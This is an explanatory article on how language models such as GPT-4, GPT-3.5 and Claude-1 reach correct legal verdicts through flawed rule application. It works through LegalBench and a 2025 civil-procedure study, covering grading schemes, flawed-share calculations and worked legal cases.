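# Correct legal conclusions reached through flawed rule application by language models

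## What does it mean for a right legal verdict to rest on a misapplied rule?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer legal questions and explain their answers. The final answer, such as "no jurisdiction" or "option D", is the verdict, and the written reasoning for it is the analysis. A model can reach the right verdict while misstating the rule, misreading a fact or skipping a step that the rule requires. A test that checks only the verdict misses these errors, so some researchers, many of them lawyers, also grade the analysis.

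*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 legal tasks for testing language models. In one simple test case, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000 over legal malpractice. The question is whether a federal court has "diversity jurisdiction", the power to hear a case because the two sides come from different states. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly answered no and added, also correctly, that the amount was too small. But it also wrote that the parties were "not diverse because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", which reverses the rule, since parties are diverse when they come from different states.

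The diversity jurisdiction rule in section 1332 of title 28 of the U.S. Code has two elements, or required conditions. The suit must be between citizens of different states, and the amount at stake must exceed $75,000, excluding interest and costs. A claim for exactly $75,000 fails. If there are several parties, no plaintiff may share a state with any defendant. One plaintiff's separate claims against one defendant are added together. In another LegalBench case, Ava sues Theodore for $70,000 and $6,000, so the amount is sufficient, and jurisdiction fails only because both are from Rhode Island. Guha and colleagues expect first-year law students to do this task perfectly.

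Now raise Sophia's claim to $84,000 and leave everything else alone. The right verdict becomes yes, since Nebraska is not Washington and $84,000 is more than $75,000. A model that carried over the misreading would find the amount sufficient, find the parties "not diverse", and answer no. The error that did no damage at $34,000 now produces a wrong verdict. (This variant is a thought experiment, and GPT-3.5 might well have handled it. One garbled sentence is thin evidence of a stable misreading.)

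In the original answer, GPT-3.5 based its final conclusion on the amount alone, so by its own reasoning the verdict did not depend on the mistake about diversity. If it had answered no *only* because the parties were "not diverse", the verdict would still have been right, but nothing in the analysis would have supported it. That would have been clearly worse. Graders who ask whether an analysis contains an error will mark both answers down, and they have a reason to, because someone who learned the rule from either one would get the $84,000 case wrong.

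### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

American law schools teach students to build a legal answer in four steps, known by the acronym IRAC. For Sophia's suit they run:

- **Issue:** does a federal court have diversity jurisdiction over Sophia's claim against Ava?
- **Rule:** it does if the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.
- **Application:** Nebraska and Washington are different states, so the parties are diverse; $34,000 does not exceed $75,000, so the amount falls short.
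- **Conclusion:** there is no diversity jurisdiction.

GPT-3.5 made its mistake in rule application, the step just before the verdict. Rule application means deciding, element by element, whether the facts meet the conditions of the rule.

Most rules require more than comparing two numbers. Guha and colleagues illustrate IRAC with BusinessMart, a company that sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work, and runs a factory in Florida. The question is where it has its "principal place of business", which the Supreme Court defined in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* as the place from which a company's high-level officers direct and control it. To reach the answer, California, the application step has to add that a chief executive and a board count as such officers, which neither the rule nor the facts state. If a model applied the wrong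 test and looked only for the headquarters building, it would also answer California, and a reader who saw only the verdict could not detect the mistake. The verdict would be wrong only for a company whose officers ran it from somewhere other than its official headquarters.

Researchers first measured the problem by scoring conclusions and rule application separately. In a short forerunner of LegalBench, Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) tested five models of the GPT-3 generation. They gave credit for a conclusion if the yes or no was right, and for an application if the model's explanation was legally coherent. Even when a model did well on a task's conclusions, its application score on that task was almost always significantly lower.

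### Sorting the answers

A verdict can be right or wrong, and its analysis can be sound, contain an error, or be conclusory. A conclusory analysis restates the rule, the facts and the verdict without the inference that links them. The table below illustrates the six combinations with Sophia's $34,000 claim. All the entries except GPT-3.5's answer are invented.

| Analysis | Right verdict (no jurisdiction) | Wrong verdict (jurisdiction) |
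|---|---|---|
| Sound | "The parties are diverse, but $34,000 does not exceed $75,000." | Only by a slip: correct findings on both elements, then a last line that contradicts them. |
| Flawed | GPT-3.5's answer: the amount is too small, and parties from different states are "not diverse". | "The parties are diverse, and $34,000 exceeds $75,000." |
| Conclusory | "The rule requires diverse parties and more than $75,000. Sophia is from Nebraska, Ava is from Washington, and the claim is for $34,000. So there is no jurisdiction." | The same text, ending "So there is jurisdiction." |

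The top right cell is nearly empty because, when a question has one correct answer, correct findings on every element allow only one verdict. In the conclusory row, an analysis with the right verdict contains no false statement, so a grader looking for errors will pass it, even though it doesn't show whether the model compared $34,000 with $75,000 or guessed.

The left-hand column is the one that matters here, and the useful number is the share of it that contains mistakes. Call the number of right verdicts R, and the number of right verdicts whose analysis is clean, that is, free of error, C. Then:

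flawed share = (R − C) / R

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 verdicts right, and gives an error-free analysis for 60 of those 80. The flawed share of its right verdicts is therefore 20 / 80, or 25%.

The flawed share is the fraction of right verdicts whose analysis contains an error. For this model it is 25%, and the gap between the verdict and analysis scores is 80 minus 60, or 20 points. A weaker model with 40 right verdicts, 20 of them reached through error-free analysis, has the same 20-point gap but a flawed share of 50%. The gap doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated over all the questions, including those the model got wrong.

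Some clean analyses may also end in wrong verdicts, the slip shown in the table. If five of the first model's 60 clean analyses do, only 55 of its right verdicts have clean analyses. The flawed share then rises to 25 / 80, about 31%, while the gap between the published scores stays at 20 points. If researchers collect verdicts with one prompt and explanations with another, as in LegalBench, the flawed share cannot be calculated from the two averages, because the calculation requires each verdict to be paired with its own analysis.

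Under this definition, a conclusory analysis without an error counts as clean, so a model that hardly explains anything can have a low share of flawed analyses. A single error makes an analysis flawed, however little the conclusion depends on it. GPT-3.5's remark about diversity, which its conclusion did not use, therefore counts as much as an error that determined the verdict. A long analysis also has more chances to contain an error than a short one.

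### Why lawyers care about the reasons

Someone deciding whether to file in federal court might care only about the verdict, and American law partly supports that view. A federal appeals court may uphold a lower court's judgment on any ground the record supports, even one the lower court rejected. Anderson (2023), in *Right for Any Reason*, notes that the Supreme Court called this rule settled in 1924, after courts had applied it for nearly a century. The main argument for the rule is that it saves effort, since sending back a case with only one possible outcome would produce the same judgment with better reasons. Anderson thinks the rule is useful but wants courts to treat it as optional, because it can lead them to decide points the parties never argued. The Supreme Court treats statutes similarly. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that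 the Court regularly upholds them on grounds other than those Congress stated.

Government agencies get no such help, and the leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganize it. The Commission found no fraud or secrecy, but it refused to let those shares convert into stock of the new company like everyone else's, on the ground that court-made principles of fairness forbade managers to trade at such a time. The Court found no such prohibition in the precedents. The Commission also defended its order by citing its long experience with reorganizations and the strategic position of managers in them. The Court accepted that Congress had given the Commission broad power to act on considerations like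 these. But the Commission had not relied on them when it decided, and the Court would judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

Appeals courts treat agencies more strictly than trial judges because of what an appeals court has the power to decide. It can supply a missing point of law itself, since it has the power to state the law. But it cannot make a policy judgment that Congress gave to the agency, and it cannot review a judgment whose grounds it does not know. The same opinion similarly limits the rule for lower courts: if the right result depends on a fact that only a jury could find, the appeals court may not find it. Justice Black, dissenting, thought the Commission's grounds were already clear enough and complained that the Court was sending the case back for a change of wording. The later history lends his complaint some support, since the Commission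 ruled against the managers again and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947 as an allowable administrative judgment.

Still, misapplying one element of a rule can weaken the support for an order, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023) illustrates. The agency had barred a former bank chief from the industry and fined him $125,000. The statute required misconduct, harm to the bank or personal gain "by reason of" the misconduct, and dishonesty or disregard for the bank's soundness. The agency misapplied the second element by holding that the misconduct need not be the proximate cause of the harm, which means, roughly, a cause direct enough for the law to count. An appeals court noticed the mistake but reviewed the record itself and upheld the penalties. The Supreme Court reversed and sent the case back to the agency. The appeals court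 had concluded that the banker could be held responsible for only part of $6.4 million in loan losses and for none of the bank's investigative and legal costs, and the agency might have chosen a lighter penalty for that smaller harm.

The Court left one exception. If the law requires an agency to reach a particular result, a wrong explanation is no reason to undo it. Sophia's claim is similar because at $34,000 nobody has discretion to exercise, so the confusion about diversity is harmless in her lawsuit. The confusion still matters because people reuse legal reasons. In a common-law system such as the American one, the reasoning a court needed for its decision binds later courts in similar cases. A client told that parties from different states are "not diverse" may also act on that advice the next time, when $84,000 is at stake.

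A similar problem arises in training AI systems. Developers train models on labels from an AI labeler, a language model that compares or scores other models' outputs under written principles. The label is like a legal verdict, and the written reasoning that supports it, called a rationale, is like the legal analysis. So a labeler can pick the right output while misapplying the principle it cites.

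## What did lawyers find when they graded models' explanations in LegalBench?

LegalBench scores a model's verdicts and explanations separately on twelve of its tasks. Six are versions of the diversity jurisdiction question in Sophia's suit against Ava, and the hardest of these has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant. The other six ask about hearsay, trademarks, telemarketing, sales contracts, a court's power over a particular defendant, and the debts a company takes on when it buys another company's assets. Guha and colleagues chose questions with one objectively correct answer, so the scores don't measure how well models do on disputes where good lawyers disagree.

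### Scoring the verdict and the explanation

To score verdicts, the researchers gave a model written instructions, up to eight solved examples and a new case, then compared the first line of its reply with the answer key. To score explanations, they also told the model to explain its reasoning and let it write up to 150 tokens (roughly 110 words), or 300 for the hardest diversity task. They collected explanations only from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-1, because mainly the larger models can write them.

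A person with legal training then checked the explanations against an answer guide, which lists the inferences each case requires and the common mistakes. The grader gave each explanation two pass-or-fail grades.

- **Correctness:** the explanation contains no error. Guha and colleagues list five kinds: misstating the rule, misstating the facts, asserting the wrong outcome, faulty logic and bad arithmetic. A wrong intermediate step also fails, such as calling the rental of a boat a contract for services. So does a fact that the case never mentions.
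- **Analysis:** the explanation contains the inferences that lead from the facts to the verdict. An explanation that fails correctness fails this grade automatically, however much reasoning it contains.

Guha and colleagues illustrate the grades with a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bicycle for $50. The model must decide which body of law governs it. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) covers sales of movable goods, and the common law covers contracts for land and services, so the correct answer is the UCC. The prompt includes this rule, so a gap in legal knowledge can't explain a model's mistakes.

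One sample answer says the common law applies because it governs all goods, and fails on both correctness and analysis. Another repeats the facts and reaches the right conclusion without the inference that connects them, so it passes on correctness but fails on analysis. The third includes that inference, "a bike is a good," and passes on both.

None of these samples combines a correct verdict with an error in the reasoning. An invented example is "The UCC governs this contract, because the UCC governs every contract for $50 or more." That answer would fail correctness, just like the answer that picked the common law, so you can't tell from a failing grade whether the verdict was wrong or only the reasons for it.

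Every explanation graded correct also has the right verdict, because a wrong outcome counts as an error. So if the verdict and correctness scores came from the same answers, they would be enough to calculate what share of the right verdicts had flawed explanations.

### What the averages imply

The table gives each model's average over the twelve tasks, in percent. The last column is calculated from the published scores by putting the averages into the formula for the flawed share. Guha and colleagues do not report it.

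| Model | Verdict | Correctness | Analysis | Implied flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 | about 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 | about 25% |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 | about 23% |

For GPT-3.5, the calculation is (78.0 − 58.5) / 78.0 = 25%, so taken at face value, a quarter of its correct verdicts came with a mistake in the explanation.

The figure is rough, mainly because the verdicts and the explanations come from different answers. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 78.0% of the time when it answered briefly, but the formula should use its accuracy when it also had to explain itself. If that accuracy was 85%, the flawed share rises to 31%, and if it was 70%, the share falls to 16%.

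Some evidence suggests that models reach better verdicts when they explain their reasoning first. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) tried prompts that make a model reason step by step before it answers. Their best model's verdict score rose from 0.58 to 0.79 on personal jurisdiction (a court's power over a particular defendant) and from 0.42 to 0.54 on trademarks. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both false alarms and misses. If explaining also improved verdicts in 2023, the shares in the table are too low. But the 2022 study used an older model and different prompts, and small changes of wording can matter a lot. When Guha and colleagues rewrote the instructions for five LegalBench tasks in plain language, GPT-3.5's verdict score on one of them changed by as much as 21 points, which is more than any gap in the table.

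The correctness scores put an upper limit on how often a right verdict came with a flawed explanation. GPT-3.5 wrote an error-free explanation 58.5% of the time, so even if all its verdicts in that run were right, at most 41.5% of them had flawed explanations. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 18% for GPT-4 and 39% for Claude-1. The scores give no useful minimum, because every flawed explanation might have come with a wrong verdict.

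The two scores are also calculated differently. Correctness is a plain proportion. For most tasks the verdict score is balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on each possible answer so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. If the answer is no in 40 cases and yes in 10, a model that misses only three of the yes cases is right 94% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100 + 70) / 2, or 85%. Something like this may explain why GPT-4 scored higher for correct explanations (94.0) than for verdicts (91.4) on personal jurisdiction, which would make the formula give a flawed share below zero.

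The successor liability task, which is about a buyer's inherited debts, distorts the averages in the other direction. A buyer of assets normally escapes the seller's debts, but there are exceptions, and one set of facts can trigger several. A model that finds only some of them gets partial credit for its verdict, but an explanation with any mistake gets no credit for correctness. GPT-4 scored 57.1 on verdicts and 19.1 on correctness, by far its largest gap. Without this task, GPT-4's implied flawed share falls from about 9% to about 5%, so its figure depends heavily on how the task was marked. The shares for GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 fall much less, to 22% and 21%.

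Sampling adds more noise because the grader read every explanation for six of the tasks but only 30 for each diversity task, and the diversity tasks make up half of the average. One answer out of 30 moves a score by more than three points. The 150-token limit could raise or lower scores, since it might cut off a mistake or an inference that the grader wanted to see. With only one grader, the results don't show how often a second lawyer would have marked the same explanation differently.

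The appendix gives scores for each task but not for each answer. Some of the gaps between verdict and explanation scores are too wide for noise to explain. On the hardest diversity task, GPT-3.5 scored 77.3 for verdicts, but only 2 of its 30 explanations were free of error. On another diversity task, Claude-1 scored 97.9 for verdicts, but only 13 of its 30 explanations were free of error. Over all six diversity tasks, the implied flawed share is about 30% for both models and 6% for GPT-4. The diversity rule mostly requires comparing states and adding up dollars, yet by this measure the two weaker models did worse on it than on the twelve tasks together.

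### Errors that left the verdict standing

On the diversity jurisdiction tasks, models sometimes made simple arithmetic errors, such as writing that $50,000 is greater than $75,000. Their mistakes on other tasks were harder to spot.

In one personal jurisdiction case, Ana, who lives in Texas, visits Louisiana and meets David, who runs a bike shop. She buys a bike from him and rides it home, but just after she crosses the border, the seat explodes and injures her. She sues David in Louisiana. A state's courts can hear any claim against a person whose permanent home, or domicile, is in that state. They can also hear a claim against someone who lives elsewhere if that person has enough dealings with the state and the claim arises from those dealings.

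Claude-1 correctly answered that the Louisiana court had jurisdiction. Its first reason was that David was domiciled in Louisiana. The facts don't include where David lives, so the grader failed the explanation.

But Claude-1 also argued that David did business in Louisiana through his shop and that Ana's claim arose from the sale of the bike there. That argument is enough to support its conclusion without the invented domicile, much as GPT-3.5's answer about Sophia still supported its conclusion despite its mistake about diversity.

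With slightly different facts, the invented domicile would decide the answer. Suppose David had instead driven into Ana in Texas, and she sued him in Louisiana. Her claim would have nothing to do with his shop, so the court would have jurisdiction only if he lived in Louisiana. A model that assumed he was domiciled there because he has a shop there would conclude without any basis that the court has jurisdiction.

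The facts don't quite establish that David's shop is in Louisiana either, only that Ana met him while she was visiting. Claude-1's answer placed the shop there, and in the published comment the grader objected only to the domicile. That seems sensible, since almost any reader would assume the same location. Still, the grader had to decide which unstated facts a reader may assume, and a stricter or more lenient lawyer could decide differently.

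The telemarketing task produced a different kind of mistake. Models had to decide whether a company's conduct violated either of two neighboring subsections of a federal rule, one that forbids telemarketers to omit certain required disclosures and one that forbids misrepresentations. Guha and colleagues describe explanations that correctly identify a missing disclosure but cite the subsection on misrepresentation. The conclusion that the company broke the rule can still be right, because violating either subsection is enough.

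The wrong citation doesn't matter to a consumer who only wants to know if the call was illegal, but it does matter to a lawyer who copies it into a complaint. The lawyer would be accusing the company of lying when the facts show only that it withheld information, and the company could truthfully answer that it made no false statement.

An explanation fails the correctness grade whether it cites the wrong subsection, invents a domicile or relies entirely on a false argument. The grade is therefore a good test of whether a lawyer could hand over the text unchanged, but it is less useful for judging whether the reasoning supports the conclusion.

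### Answers with no errors and no reasons

Explanations that only state a conclusion pass LegalBench's correctness grade. In one case, Martha makes hats in Oregon and markets them in California, Oregon and Washington. Alex, who is from Maine, buys a hat while visiting Oregon, is later injured by it, and sues her in Washington. Claude-1's whole explanation was "No. There is not personal jurisdiction." The conclusion is correct because the claim did not arise from anything Martha did in Washington. The explanation contains no errors, but it gives no reason for the conclusion.

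Guha and colleagues added the analysis grade for answers like this one, after they noticed that models often restated a rule without referring to the facts. An explanation with an error automatically fails analysis, so the gap between the correctness and analysis grades is the share of explanations that are error-free but conclusory. That gap averages about 2.5 points for GPT-4 and Claude-1. For GPT-3.5 it is 14.3 points, which means that about a quarter of its error-free explanations lacked the necessary inference.

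On the contract task with Alice and Bob, GPT-3.5 scored 100 for both verdicts and correctness, so its implied flawed share is zero, even though its analysis score was 47.8. In more than half of these cases, it gave the right body of law without inferring whether the thing for sale was a good, which the answer depends on. On personal jurisdiction, 34 of its 50 explanations were free of error, but only 5 contained analysis.

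If conclusory explanations count as flawed, the implied shares rise to about 11% for GPT-4, 26% for Claude-1 and 43% for GPT-3.5. One could argue that they shouldn't count. A lawyer asked whether a bicycle sale falls under the UCC might reasonably just say yes, because a bicycle is obviously movable. But readers can't check reasoning that isn't given, and this matters much more for hearsay than for a bicycle sale.

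GPT-4 left out the reasoning most often on the hearsay task. Of its 94 explanations, 71 contained no error and 45 contained analysis. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers at trial to prove that the statement is true. In one case, the issue is whether Henry negligently hit Kelly with his car, and the evidence is Kelly's statement that a witness told her Henry was on his phone. GPT-4 correctly called this hearsay, noting that the statement was made outside court and was offered to prove that Henry was on his phone.

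The grader still failed GPT-4 on analysis because it had not explained how Henry's being on the phone bears on whether he drove negligently, which is the reason for offering the statement. That mark looks harsh, since most readers would fill in the missing link without noticing it was missing.

GPT-4's verdicts on other hearsay cases make the mark look fairer. Guha and colleagues sorted the cases by type. On 29 ordinary examples, where someone offers an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were each right 97% of the time. In another 20 cases, the statement is not hearsay because someone offers it for a different purpose. For example, a party might offer a threat to show that the listener was afraid, whether or not the speaker meant it. GPT-4 was right on 45% of these cases and GPT-3.5 on 25%.

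A model that ignored a statement's purpose and called every out-of-court statement hearsay would get all of the ordinary cases right and all of the other 20 wrong. GPT-3.5 came fairly close to doing this, so many of its right verdicts on ordinary hearsay may have come from applying one element of the rule and skipping the other. The groups are small, and Guha and colleagues warn against treating them as rigorous statistics. But the step the grader found missing from the answer about Henry's phone also concerns the statement's purpose, which GPT-4 got wrong more often than not when the verdict depended on it.

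This check can be done without reading the explanations, using pairs of cases that differ in one element. A model that skips that element must get one case in each pair wrong.

### Using the scores today

Guha and colleagues collected the answers from three models between May and August 2023. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the 9% for GPT-4 shouldn't serve as an estimate for a current system. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, still counts LegalBench itself among the popular benchmarks for evaluating language models on legal work.

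Guha and colleagues also released their answer guides, so another lawyer can grade a newer model against the same list of required inferences. It would be sensible this time to take the model's verdict from the same answer as its explanation, so that the share of correct verdicts with flawed explanations can be calculated from the grades rather than estimated, as above.

Memorization is a bigger problem now than it was in 2023, when the researchers already could not rule out that some tasks had leaked into the models' training data. The tasks have been public ever since, so a newer model might have memorized the answers, and perhaps the approved reasoning. Testing with new cases would avoid this. They are easy to make for diversity jurisdiction, because Guha and colleagues generated the 2022 cases by computer from six templates, and anyone can fill those with new names, states and amounts.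 New hearsay and personal jurisdiction cases would take more work, because a lawyer would have to write them by hand, as people did for the originals.

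## How often did a right answer on civil procedure questions rest on a false premise?

LegalBench can only give rough flawed shares, because its verdicts and explanations come from different answers. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) took both from the same answer, so their scores give the flawed share directly. They tested five models on 175 multiple-choice questions about American civil procedure, the rules on where and how people may sue. By their main measure, about 40% of the right verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-4o came with an error in the analysis, and the share was higher for the other four models. But human graders found far fewer errors behind right verdicts in a smaller set of answers from those four models.

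### Questions that supply the law

The questions come from *The Glannon Guide to Civil Procedure*, a textbook by Joseph Glannon. Each question follows a short introduction to the relevant law, and Glannon then explains why each option is right or wrong. Bongard, Held and Habernal (2022) turned the book into a public dataset, with his permission, in *The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure*. Each question has three to five options, and by their calculation random guessing would get 24.5% right.

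Mishra and colleagues gave each model the introduction, the question and the options, and asked it to reason in numbered steps before choosing an answer. The introduction states the rule, so a model doesn't have to remember it, and a mistake in the analysis usually means the model misread or misapplied something in the prompt.

Besides GPT-4o, Mishra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo and two much smaller models that anyone can download, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models averaged between 3.7 and 5.6 steps per question. The researchers call each step a premise and the final choice the conclusion.

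### Naming the errors

A premise can go wrong in three ways. It is a misinterpretation if it gets the law, the facts or the answer options wrong, applies a rule incorrectly or incompletely, or leaves out part of the text. It is a factual hallucination if it contradicts the facts or invents one. It is irrelevant if it doesn't help answer the question, and this counts as an error even if the premise is true.

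Wrong conclusions can follow from false premises or from incomplete ones. For right conclusions there are three error labels:

- Right conclusion from false premises: at least one premise contains an error, and the model still picks the correct option.
- Right conclusion from incomplete premises: the premises contain no error but don't fully justify the choice.
- Right conclusion with hallucinated content: the model gives the correct letter, but the text it writes next to the letter doesn't match that option.

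A case about a drug contract illustrates the first label. Castor, a California company, sues Pollux, also from California, in state court for breach of contract. Pollux argues that federal patent law forbids him to make the drug, then removes the case to federal court. A defendant may do this only if the plaintiff could have originally filed there. Castor could not have, because the two sides are from the same state and the contract claim arises under state law. Pollux's federal defense doesn't change that, so the removal was improper.

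One model picked the correct option, but it reasoned that removal was improper because Castor had sued in state court. Every removed case starts in state court, so this reasoning would rule out all removal. If Castor had sued under a federal statute, removal would normally have been proper, and the same premise would have led to the wrong answer.

Incomplete premises are easiest to see in a wrong answer. In one question, Perrone sues Margules in the fictional state of Acadia over a defamatory phone call that Margules made from Montana. Acadia's statute covers only people who were physically in the state when they caused the harm, so it doesn't cover Margules. Three of the four answer options include this conclusion. Two of them, B and C, differ only on whether the Constitution would let the court hear the case. One model wrote three correct premises about the statute and none about the Constitution,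 then picked B, which is wrong. If it had picked C, its answer would have been right despite the same gap in its analysis.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models solve logic puzzles, uses a similar category. It labels a step "fortuitous correctness" when a flawed premise happens to give a correct conclusion.

### The scores

Mishra and colleagues compute three numbers for each model. Accuracy (A) is the share of right verdicts. Soundness (S) is the share of premises without an error, calculated for each answer and then averaged:

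S = sound premises / all premises

Correctness (C) is the average of a pass-or-fail grade:

C = 1 if every premise is free of error and the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise

If an answer reaches the right verdict but one of its five premises is flawed, it scores 0.8 for soundness, 1 for accuracy and 0 for correctness. Correctness requires a right verdict, so the flawed share of right answers is (A − C) / A, where A is accuracy and C is correctness. For GPT-4o that is (73.7 − 44.5) / 73.7, or 40%. Mishra and colleagues report the scores, from which the last column is calculated.

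| Model | Soundness (%) | Accuracy (%) | Correctness (%) | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 73.7 | 44.5 | 40% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 73.8 | 72.5 | 41.7 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.7 | 41.7 | 21.7 | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.3 | 45.1 | 13.7 | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 37.1 | 13.1 | 65% |

Mishra and colleagues emphasize the gap between accuracy and correctness, which averages about 27 points. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap, at 20 points, but a larger share of its right answers were flawed than for either GPT-4 model.

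One flawed premise is enough to fail an answer, so correctness can be low even when most premises are sound. If errors were independent, an answer with five premises, each with an 80% chance of being sound, would be free of flawed premises only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The same calculation with GPT-4o's figures gives about 26%. About 45% of its answers actually had no flawed premises, so its errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

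The scores also show how often a model got the verdict right when its answer failed the correctness test, which is (A − C) / (1 − C). For the two weakest models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, this is 26% and 28%, barely better than guessing. It is 36% for Llama and 53% for both GPT-4 models, about twice the guessing rate. For GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, either many of the errors made no difference to the verdict, or the models reached it by reasoning other than what they wrote down, or the grader saw errors that weren't there. Mishra and colleagues favor the second explanation and suggest that models rely on superficial patterns from training, but their scores can't show which explanation is right.

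GPT-4o gave 11 answers with the correct letter but the wrong text, and Llama gave 13. The accuracy scores appear to treat these as wrong. If they count as correct answers with flawed analysis, the flawed share of correct answers rises to 45% for GPT-4o and 73% for Llama.

### The automatic evaluator and the human graders

The scores in the table come from GPT-4o, which Mishra and colleagues used to grade all 875 answers because a person needed 30 to 60 minutes for each one. Three separate prompts check for any error, for misinterpretations and for irrelevant premises. A fourth check generates questions about each premise and answers them from the source text to catch invented facts. GPT-4o then merges the results and compares the tested model's choice with the answer key. If the choice is right and any premise has an error, the answer is labeled "right conclusion from false premises". This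 last step doesn't check whether the conclusion depended on the flawed premise.

Four students (two undergraduates and two graduates) graded answers to 30 of the questions from every model except GPT-4o, to build the taxonomy and check the evaluator. Mishra and colleagues report the results both as scores and as counts of each error label. The two differ slightly, though they should agree, and for two models the labels add up to 29 answers instead of 30. The table gives both.

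| Model | Flawed share from the students' scores | Flawed share from the students' labels | Flawed share from the evaluator, all 175 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 3 of 18 (17%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 of 13 (38%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 of 8 (50%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 65% |

The students' shares are lower for every model, but the comparison is imperfect because both the questions and the graders differ. The 30 questions seem to have been harder than average, since GPT-4-turbo got 60% of them right against 72.5% of the full set. The samples are also small. Still, if GPT-4-turbo's true share were 42%, a random draw of 18 right verdicts would contain three or fewer flawed ones only about 2% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the gap very well.

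A better explanation, at least for GPT-4-turbo, is that the evaluator raises false alarms. Mishra and colleagues ran it on the same 120 answers that the students had graded. It flagged 25 of the 28 GPT-4-turbo premises in which the students had found an error. But it also flagged 16 of the 120 premises that they had passed, so the students disagreed with about two in five of its flags. It passed only 12 of the 16 whole answers in which the students had found no errors.

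If the evaluator also passes three quarters of GPT-4-turbo's clean answers on the full set, and never passes a flawed one, the true correctness score would be 41.7 / 0.75, or about 56%, and the flawed share would fall from 42% to 23%. That correction is based on only 16 answers, so it could easily be far off. It doesn't change Llama's score, because the evaluator agreed with the students on all nine of Llama's clean answers. Llama's drop from 70% to under 40% must come from the choice of questions, chance, or something else that the paper doesn't explain.

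In other fields, too, model graders can wrongly mark steps in correct answers as errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert checked 15 steps that a model grader had marked as errors in correct answers, and only 7 of them were errors.

The students may have been too lenient. For GPT-4-turbo, they and the evaluator gave nearly the same soundness score (74.8% on the 30 questions, 73.8% on all 175), but almost all the errors the students found were in answers with a wrong verdict. They had instructions to consult Glannon's explanation, so they knew which verdicts were right and may have read the reasoning behind those less suspiciously. They also made mistakes. In their note on the Pollux answer, for example, they described Castor's claim as a tort, although in the question it is for breach of contract.

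As a check, three of the students separately graded ten Mistral answers, and their agreement was high. The average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82. But the check covered only Mistral's answers, where errors are probably easier to spot than in GPT-4-turbo's.

The choice of model grader matters even more than the choice of human graders. Mishra and colleagues also ran the evaluator using the same prompts but replacing GPT-4o with Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash. On Mistral's answers, Gemini still caught 78% of the errors but recognized only 21% of the error-free premises as error-free. Such a grader would find a flaw in nearly every multi-step answer, so the measured share of flawed answers would approach 100% for any model.

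GPT-4o's headline flawed share of 40% is uncertain. No student graded its answers, so nobody knows how often the evaluator, which was also GPT-4o, misjudged them. If it raised false alarms at the same rate as it did for GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o's flawed share would be about 20%. For GPT-4-turbo, a share of around 20% fits the evidence better than 42%.

### Two answers about Marla

Whether a right answer counts as flawed also depends on what graders treat as an error. Mishra and colleagues illustrate their evaluator with a question about Marla, who grew up in Montana and moves to Denver on a six-month lease to take a two-year hair styling course. If she likes the course, she will finish it and look for work in Denver or elsewhere in the West, perhaps in Montana. If she doesn't, she will quit and look for work, hopefully in Denver.

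Marla's domicile determines her state citizenship in a diversity case. Under the test in Glannon's introduction, her domicile is the last state where she lived with the intent to remain indefinitely, meaning without a plan to leave at a definite time or after a definite event. She has no such plan, so she is domiciled in Colorado.

One model wrote that Marla's intent was "somewhat ambiguous", summarized her plans fairly accurately, and concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado because she had no definite plans to leave. The evaluator marked the premise about ambiguity as a misinterpretation, reasoning that her plans are open-ended, so the whole answer counted as a right conclusion from false premises.

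But the caption of the paper's first figure explains the correct answer by saying that Marla's "ambiguous plans indicate an intent to remain in Denver indefinitely". If the premise is an error, the caption contains nearly the same one. You could defend the evaluator by separating plans from intent, since ambiguous plans can satisfy the test while an ambiguous intent might not. That seems a thin distinction to fail an answer on, especially since the model then applied the test correctly. The example Mishra and colleagues chose as a showcase therefore looks like a false alarm.

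On the same question, Mistral also chose Colorado, but it relied partly on the false premise that Marla's intent to stay "for the duration of her program" could make Colorado her domicile. The test excludes stays with a fixed end. Glannon's introduction gives the example of Acari, an actor who leaves Hawaii for a one-year job in California and plans to move to New York afterwards. He remains domiciled in Hawaii, but under Mistral's premise his domicile would be California.

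The evaluator caught this mistake and gave Mistral's answer the same label as the first one. The two answers count equally toward the flawed share, although a lawyer could safely rely only on the first.

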